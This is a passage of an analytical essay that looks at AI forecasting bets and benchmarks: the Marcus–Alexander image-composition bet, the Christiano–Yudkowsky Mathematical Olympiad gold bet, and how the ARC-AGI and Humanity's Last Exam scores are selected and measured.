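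Alexander had a better answer: models did about as well on new prompts of the same difficulty. A reader proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Marcus himself reports that ChatGPT 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Leaked answers can't easily explain these successes, whereas the original five prompts had been public for three years and could no longer settle the question alone. One commenter suggested having Gwern or someone else write extra prompts of similar complexity when the bet came due. Sealed prompts would also have worked, though with less openness about how hard they were.

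The second premise is that success on some prompts doesn't show mastery of the underlying ability. Different mechanisms can produce the same picture, so a handful of outputs is weak evidence of which one a system uses. In 2022 Marcus had recommended a much larger test, Winoground, with 1,600 items, in which a system has to match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90%, and the models of the time did little better than chance. Five prompts chosen by a blogger can't replace that test, and Alexander had conceded in 2022 that his results were only "some evidence".

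But a small test can refute a general claim even when it is far too small to establish one. Many of Alexander's commenters believed that the models of 2022 were failing because their whole approach ruled out compositional meaning. If that were true, no later model built on the same approach should have put the lipstick on the fox, the hat on the cat and the bell on the tail at the first attempt. The result is strong evidence that this kind of system can sometimes do the task, but only weak evidence that it can do so reliably.

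It is less clear whether the result supports scaling, the idea that bigger models and more data are enough. Some commenters suspected that ChatGPT 4o improved because OpenAI had merged its image and text models more closely, and others complained that OpenAI had explained too little for anyone to tell.

Marcus's third premise is that fresh prompts still failed. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It got something wrong four times in a row. He says he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. These prompts were both new and much harder than the ones in the bet, so the results don't show whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures. A test of the leak theory would have to hold difficulty constant, which the diver and frisbee prompts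 roughly do.

Marcus's frequent co-author Ernest Davis ran a more systematic test. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 old prompts with three attempts each, telling ChatGPT after every failure what was wrong. It had failed 11 of them in November 2024 and failed four in July 2025. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it still gave an aeroplane both eagle's wings and ordinary ones. It also failed one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis added that prompt because the model had just had trouble with pedals, so the failure is better evidence of a persistent weakness than of memorised answers to the other prompts.

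### Deeper patterns and a harder fox

Alexander drew a broad conclusion from his small bet. His critics say that AI matches patterns but lacks real understanding. He thinks pattern-matching and understanding differ in degree. In his view, a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call this understanding once the patterns are as deep as those a person can match. He admits this "isn't quite right", because people still have a kind of mental agency that AI mostly lacks, but he regards that as a large difference of degree as well.

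Alexander then described a prompt of his own that ChatGPT 4o couldn't get quite right. He had asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder, with a key in the raven's mouth. The fox was to be reading a newspaper whose headline announced that Alexander had won his bet. In one attempt, according to a commenter, the raven sat on a shoulder that wasn't properly attached to the fox. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and has to remember all of it. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan, by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and then continuing. He said he couldn't prove any of this, and that the comparison is awkward because the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

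His explanation fits the fox, which had many details to keep straight, but it fits Davis's failures badly. "An aeroplane with eagle's wings" has only one unusual feature, so there is little to keep track of. Alexander's commenters listed similar failures, such as clocks that kept showing ten past ten, the usual time in photographs, whatever time they asked for. In these cases the model seems to produce a very common picture instead of the requested one. That is closer to Marcus's diagnosis, that the models follow the statistics of images without enough knowledge of how things are put together. It is also compatible with Alexander's if the right pattern is simply a deeper one, but his theory can accommodate almost any picture unless someone says beforehand how deep the patterns ought to be by a given year.

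### Image models in 2026

Marcus ended his 2025 reply by predicting that such counterexamples would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027" because of limitations built into large language models. Soon afterwards he tried Google's new image editor and reported in *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you* that he made it fail on his first attempt. He slightly altered one of Davis's rabbit prompts for a second test, in case Google had trained on the original.

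OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the improvement over the first version to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) relays a figure of 99% for the new model's lettering accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for Google's Nano Banana Pro. Earlier models were notoriously bad at lettering, but it is a different skill from keeping track of parts.

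The 2026 evidence on whether image models can handle the parts of objects mostly favours Marcus so far, though all of it is informal. Will Keleher, who asks every new model for a spider without its left front leg, writes in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that the new model came closest yet because it removed a leg, though the wrong one. When he asked for a correction, he got a spider with five legs. Labelled diagrams, which Marcus also used in 2025, were still going wrong in August 2026, when Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* discussed a badly labelled map in a presentation that carried the watermark of OpenAI's tools. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of Marcus's prompts on the newest models.

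Some researchers think the trouble is permanent for systems of this design. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) blame training data that almost never state what is absent from a picture, an architecture poorly suited to strict logic, and scoring methods that reward a plausible look. They conclude that scaling alone won't close the gap. The spider fits that account, but the violin without a bridge fits it less well, because ChatGPT failed it three times in 2024 and drew it at once in 2025.

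Marcus's prediction will probably come true, but it is looser than the bet he criticised because he set no number of failures, time limit or level of difficulty. A tester who tries 60 new prompts in an hour on a model that gets 90% of them right will still find about six failures, as many as Marcus collected in 2025. An unlimited search for mistakes can therefore make a good model look poor, while allowing ten attempts per prompt can hide a poor model's failures. If Marcus wants a bet with "more steel", as he put it to Alexander, they could agree now on the failure rate at which mistakes count as easy to find, then have a third person write a hundred new prompts in December 2027 and allow one image for each.

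## The bet on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In February 2022, Paul Christiano predicted that an AI system was unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. He also wrote down how much his views on AI would change if one did, which forecasters rarely do. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was at least twice as likely as Christiano did. They bet their credibility as forecasters, not money. In July 2025, two companies announced that their AI systems had achieved gold-level scores, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

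### The contest and the two forecasts

Each country sends up to six secondary-school students to the Olympiad, where they work alone with pen and paper. They solve three problems each day for two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each solution is a written proof worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The cutoff for gold varies each year. In 2025 it was 35, the equivalent of five complete solutions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an estimate that about 20 of the 17 million US high-school students could reach it.

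The bet came out of an argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, over several days in November 2021, about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Christiano expected steady improvement in any field that attracts many researchers and much money. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence starts working once enough pieces are in place, and that most of the future is hard to predict. They struggled to name events they clearly disagreed about, and the Olympiad was one of the few they found.

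Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He chose this rule because he thought hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time, would be the most difficult for machines.

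Christiano had competed at the IMO himself, and at first he thought an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after reading old papers and finding that solving four problems had sometimes been enough for gold. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also blamed adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had searched Christiano's predictions for the one he most disagreed with, and such a search tends to find a forecaster's mistakes.

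### What a gold would change

Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He didn't define the term in the post, but it usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He would also raise his probability from 30% to 50% for a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. He reasoned that a gold would suggest engineering effort and researchers' choices limit progress more than the slow, smooth growth of models does.

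The first of these updates, from 25% to 40%, raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which by Bayes' rule implies a likelihood ratio of 2. Combined with his 8% probability of a gold, this implies he thought a gold had a 12.8% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it doesn't.

He didn't say what his forecast would be if 2025 passed without a gold, but it follows from his other numbers. His two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to 25%. A gold had an 8% chance and would have moved his forecast to 40%, which contributes 3.2 points. The remaining 21.8 points must come from the 92% chance of no gold, so his forecast in that case must be 21.8 ÷ 0.92, or 23.7%.

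| Claim | Before | After a gold | Likelihood ratio of a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

Four years without a gold should therefore have lowered his probability of transformative AI by only a little over one percentage point, because he already thought there was a 92% chance of no gold.

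Christiano's post included two qualifications that later mattered. He would update in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem. He would not update at all on a bronze or silver, which he thought much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

### One bit of credit

Christiano also promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold. This scoring rewards each forecaster according to the probability he gave to the event that happened. Yudkowsky gave a gold 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, and each doubling is worth one bit. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% he gave that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

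A reader who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and would favour Christiano by about 52 to 48 after no gold. Yudkowsky could have gained more from a gold by giving a higher probability. At 30%, the estimate one commenter offered, he would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold and lost 0.4 without one. Christiano invited him to go higher but in the end scored him at exactly 16%, so Yudkowsky won the bet without having said that a gold was likely.

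One commenter objected that a factor of two was far too much and proposed 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for no gold, which would move an even split of trust to about 51 to 49 at most. The commenter would also have given Yudkowsky more credit for a win in 2022 than for one in 2025. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people mainly wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right and had other evidence about both of them. He moved the claim about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

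The objection was probably right. Christiano's own estimate had at least doubled in a week because he read some old exam papers, without any news about AI. That is a change of at least one bit, so the gap between the two forecasts was no bigger than the effect of reading those papers.

The bet was also unlikely to teach anyone much about the forecasters. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he could expect to gain an average of about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor; if Christiano's 8% was correct, he could expect about 0.04. It would take 20 to 25 similar bets to give one of them an expected advantage of one bit, which is why Christiano wanted a larger set of bets. Earlier, in November 2021, Yudkowsky had presented EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, as a possible refutation of Christiano's view. The improvement turned out to be fairly ordinary, and Yudkowsky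 conceded "a Bayes point". Christiano answered that this wasn't a big update either.

### Why Christiano expected to learn little

Christiano also listed reasons to regard the bet as "mostly just a brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so a gold would not be evidence for one man's theory of intelligence over the other's. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet would not test whether extrapolating trends works. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value, so a sudden jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields.

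These points can be reconciled with a 15-point change in Christiano's forecast for 2040, because they mostly concern which man understands AI better, while the forecast concerns AI itself. A surprising success could make Christiano expect powerful AI sooner without showing that Yudkowsky's reasons had been right. Still, a likelihood ratio of 2 is large for one that rests on a hunch about mathematics contests.

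A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of another elite contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave a further reason for caution. Programs can often solve geometry problems by turning them into equations and doing the algebra, and there are special methods for some problems in number theory and algebra. The commenter pointed out that nearly all of the five easiest problems in 2015 were of these kinds, so a purpose-built solver might have scored 35 points that year while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. Christiano agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine. His main worry about the bet was that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a lenient year.

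If a large part of his 8% came from that possibility, the ratio should have been below 2 for an average gold and higher for one won by a general-purpose system, but the terms of the bet did not distinguish between them.

### From silver to gold

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry system solved four of the six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof was a specialised system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for a number, AlphaProof generated hundreds of candidate answers, ruled out most of them with counterexamples and tried to prove the rest. AlphaProof took longer than the students were allowed.

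This was close to the route Christiano had feared, and he later estimated that such a performance would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. Problem 3 was the hardest under his rule, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so Yudkowsky gained nothing from the silver under Christiano's terms.

Christiano tightened the conditions before the 2025 contest. When traders on Manifold asked whether a newer model could win the bet by solving the 2024 paper, he said he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone, because a model trained after July 2024 might have seen the 2024 solutions. The developers had to freeze their system before the contest. It had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and submit one proof per problem, though it could write many drafts and pick one. Only complete solutions would count. He would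 accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, 2025, and Google followed two days later. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. Either result alone would have won Yudkowsky the bet under Christiano's terms. Both companies used large language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the translation into Lean that AlphaProof had needed.

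OpenAI described an experimental reasoning model with no tools or internet access. It credited the result to general advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in letting a model think for longer, in this case for hours. The company arranged its own marking. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had trained the model further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and general hints about Olympiad problems. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, and the IMO's president confirmed the 35 points.

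The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing these scores directly with the students', because a team might go from missing bronze to reliably winning gold if it could work together for days, hand in only its best attempt, or have its leader quietly withdraw it after a bad day. He declined to comment on any company's result unless the company had disclosed its methods beforehand. His warning is a good reason to doubt that the models were as capable as a human gold medallist working alone for nine hours. It matters less for the bet, because Christiano had explicitly allowed a system to run many approaches at once. The market resolved YES, with Christiano's confirmation.

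The sixth problem remained unsolved in 2025, so Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem by then, which he had given a 4% chance. He earned almost no credit, partly because he had been so confident and partly because Yudkowsky had never named a figure. A year later, the task looked much easier. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions for the year, lists solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad as the low-end milestone in mathematics. If claims of perfect scores at the 2026 contest hold up, AI has now solved the hardest problem, one year after the bet's deadline.

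### An easy paper with one brutal problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medal should have changed the forecasts of people outside the bet only slightly. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team.

| Problem in 2025 | Subject | Difficulty rating | OpenAI and Google |
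|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | unsolved |

An Olympiad paper normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had only one hard problem, which was one of just three since 2000 that Chen rated "brutal". The other five were no harder than problems AI had already solved. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 results therefore placed the models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50, which is consistent with anything from no progress to a great deal.

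The proofs contained few surprises. Problem 1 has a short solution if you picture a triangle and see that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture it. Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability, since each model got one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the result was some evidence that training can work in other fields where people recognise good work but can't easily define it.

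Some people argued for a larger change in forecasts because of how the gold was won. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that the gold alone was surprising but not very important, and that the big news was that a general-purpose model won it without tools. The reasoning in the bet's comments supports this, because a purpose-built solver could have won gold even if AI were otherwise making no progress, while a general model would be less likely to. But in July 2025 the claim that the model was general-purpose relied on OpenAI's word. Gary Marcus noted that nobody had yet seen direct evidence for it, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

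Mathematicians also disagreed about how far skill at Olympiad problems would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, recalled arriving at university with an IMO gold medal and being no help to the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

Epoch AI showed that 2025 was a poor year for measuring progress, but the bet ran over four years, and Christiano had already allowed for easy exams in his 8% forecast. The easy exam makes the gold weaker evidence than his ratio of 2 implies, while the apparent use of general methods makes it stronger. The size of each correction is unknown, but a ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for someone who shared his forecast in 2022.

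### Whether Christiano made the update

By July 2025 hardly anyone still held the forecasts of 2022. According to one record, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 by July 2024. Before the result, Christiano wrote on Manifold that progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

Every change in the probability of a gold should also have changed the forecast for 2040. Christiano had said he would ignore a silver, but anyone who would update on a gold should also update at least a little on a silver that makes a later gold more likely. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the market probability of a gold was 45%. Christiano's forecast for transformative AI by 2040 was 40% with a gold and 23.7% without one. Anyone who accepted all three numbers should already have been at 31% (0.45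 × 40 + 0.55 × 23.7). The gold would then have added nine points instead of fifteen. Earlier in the year, when the market probability reached 85%, the same person should have been at almost 38%.

Some people went further and said the result should not change forecasts at all. Cole Wyeth, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen". Garrett Baker replied that it was still news that it happened when it did and came from that company. A market price of 45% supports Baker, because traders with something to lose evidently did not find the result obvious.

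In 2023, two years before either gold medal, Christiano's timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to the summary of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The summary doesn't specify exactly which event he meant, so the figures may not be comparable with those in the bet. If they are, he had already moved by the full amount he promised, for other reasons.

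That makes the promise nearly impossible to check. A gold with a likelihood ratio of 2 would have raised his estimate from 40% to 57%, but he had said that a single gold without the hardest problem would count for less, and by then he had reason to expect one. It is unclear whether he changed his estimate again after July 2025. Yudkowsky had told traders on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how their debate had been settled, and he hoped they would write it up. Elsewhere, opinion had shifted far more than the bet required. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that many people were by then well above 40% for 2040, and that some gave 40% for dates like 2029.

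Christiano could have kept the test useful by updating three numbers just before the 2025 contest: his probability of a gold, his forecast for 2040 with a gold, and his forecast for 2040 without one. His 2022 figures showed how a gold would have changed his forecast that year, but he knew much more about AI by the time it came.

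## Tests built from tasks that machines fail: ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers built ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam to test AI, unlike the Mathematical Olympiad, which existed long before anyone entered a machine in it. They chose tasks that the AI systems of the time failed, a practice called adversarial selection. ARC-AGI uses puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge, while Humanity's Last Exam contains questions too specialised for most people to answer. Models started near zero on both tests and then improved quickly, partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks.

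### An ARC puzzle

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than performance at any particular task. Practice can produce skill without intelligence in this sense, so a test needs tasks that nobody has practised.

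Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is an invented example, much smaller than most real ones. The letters stand for red, blue and green cells, the # signs for grey cells, and the dots for empty cells.

```
First example         Second example       Test
input     output      input    output      input     output
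R . . #   . . R #     . R .    . . .       # . . G   ?
. B . #   . . B #     B . .    . . .       # . . .
. . . #   . . . #     . . .    B R .       # . R .
                      # # #    # # #
```

In both examples, every coloured cell moves straight to the grey wall. The cells move right in the first example and down in the second, so the rule can't be "move right". They don't move a fixed distance either, because in the first example red moves two cells and blue moves one. The first output isn't a mirror image, since blue would then have stayed in the middle column. In the test, green and red slide left until they touch the wall. Neither example contains a green cell, so the solver also has to assume that colour doesn't matter.

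Real puzzles have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. Each puzzle also gives only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical learning that works on large data sets.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize publishes some tasks and hides the rest. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which has a small risk of leaking because those models run on their developers' computers. It uses a "fully private" set for its contest and guards that set more closely. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small games, with 25 in the public set and 55 in each hidden set.

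ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of these games, based on results from a panel. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level, so as many as eight could have failed a game that counts as solvable by humans. Six or more people solved many of the games, but an average tester would still score below 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%, which these selection rules don't establish.

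Whether the panel or the average tester is the right comparison depends on the definition of AGI. The panel is a reasonable standard if AGI must be able to learn any skill that a human can, but it is too demanding if AGI only has to be about as capable as a typical person.

The scores themselves don't show what percentage of games a model wins. ARC Prize counts how many actions the model takes to finish each level and compares this with a baseline, roughly the median for the people who finished that level:

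level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level. One that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, so a model that won every game at that rate would score 25% overall. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and completed no others would score 6.7%.

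Small changes in these rules can change the models' ranking when scores are low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the rules at the launch in March 2026, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. By April, ARC Prize had switched to the median tester, an easier baseline, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, while Gemini had 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline cannot lower a score, so something else must have changed too.

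### Why there are three versions

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models kept scoring poorly as they got larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in order or work out what a symbol meant. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on the previous version. Leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 was scoring 90.4% by July 2026, close to what earlier leading models had already scored.

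| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
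| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's features | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

ARC Prize doubts that the high scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI reflect general reasoning alone. A program can check the answers to grid puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, train on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. Hiding the test puzzles doesn't help much if they closely resemble the public ones.

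*ARC-AGI-3* reports one piece of evidence that models had been trained on a lot of ARC material. Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This shows familiarity with the format, but not how much of the model's score came from training on similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice less useful. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. They aimed for levels that random play would beat no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier opening levels.

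Two of the next models did no better than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggested that training on similar games could also explain it, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public.

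Witness, a private set of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning, gives this suggestion some support. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other leading models. It worked out the rules of one fairly conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One game is weak evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained. The scoring formula may also explain part of the difference, because a model that halves its actions on a level gets four times the score. It can't explain all of it, since Opus 5 also won five public games that no model had won before.

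### What the 99.9% measures

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instructions and used a setup like today's standard harness, so a model lost any reasoning it didn't write down.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this put its models at a disadvantage. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two settings, which keep a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That would be almost a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Either way, the same model did far better once it could keep its reasoning.

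Chollet accepted the two settings because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them, but he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such harness, which researchers at Duke University wrote after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on another public game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different kind of game the model scored 0% with or without it. A score achieved this way partly measures how well the people who wrote the harness anticipated the games.

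GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from the acceptable kind of harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. It tests the model together with its developer's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. Better memory therefore raised the score more than extra reasoning before each move did. The best run also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the standard harness.

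Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The increase with the standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

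### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because leading models had come close to full marks on older academic tests. It has 2,500 questions with short or multiple-choice answers. For one question, a model must name Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Others involve translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions or identifying tiny anatomical structures in birds, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026).

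For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers asked experts around the world for questions and rejected any that a leading model answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 submissions produced about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer. Expert reviewers then reduced these to 2,500. The organisers also removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and kept a private set to check whether models had memorised the public one.

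When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, about 8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1% and GPT-4o got 2.7%. By February 12, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The organisers wrote at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, so the rapid rise was roughly what they expected and should not have changed their forecasts much.

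Some of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an attempt to check and repair the exam, starting with a stage that confirmed 668 questions as correct. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. A model that scored 45% on the original may therefore score above 50% once the errors are fixed.

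The filter probably made this problem worse. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong official answers, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that remained. Reviewers would then have to find them in subjects where few people are qualified to check the answers.

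### Why the first gains look so large

Adversarial selection makes models start near zero on a test, however much they already know. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and a model always gets 200 right, always gets 600 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 200. It scores 30%. The organisers remove the 300 questions it got right, leaving the 600 it can't answer and 100 on which it was unlucky.

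If they run the same model again, it will get about 50 of those 100 right. Its score rises from 0% to 7%, although the model hasn't changed. Now suppose a better model can answer all the uncertain questions and half of the 600 that were previously impossible.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 700 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, when the organisers filter the questions | 30% | 0% |
| Original model, run again | 30% | 7% |
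| Better model | 70% | 57% |

The better model's real gain, measured on the full set, is 40 points, but its gain on the filtered set is 57. Its score is a little over twice the original model's on the full set, but eight times the repeat score on the filtered set. The first few points on a filtered exam may therefore reflect no progress, and this was probably true of some of the low scores when Humanity's Last Exam launched.

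The gap between people and machines also looks bigger than it would on an ordinary sample of questions, because the designers removed questions that models got right but didn't do the same for human experts. In ARC-AGI-3, selection directly raises the human score, because the designers rejected games that fewer than two people could finish.

Choosing a whole format that models fail has a similar effect. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have filtered ARC-AGI-3 game by game against particular models, but it replaces each version with a kind of task on which models do very badly. A chart of scores on the three versions will therefore show one steep climb after another, even if AI is improving at a constant rate.

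The time models took to reach high scores on each version is a little more informative. The first version took about five years, until o3's result. Models passed 90% on the second within 16 months of its release and nearly saturated the third in less than six, at least with the Provider Adapter. Progress seems to be accelerating, but companies also pay far more attention to ARC than they did in 2019, and a later test can be solved sooner simply because models were closer to solving it when it appeared.

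### How much a solved version should count

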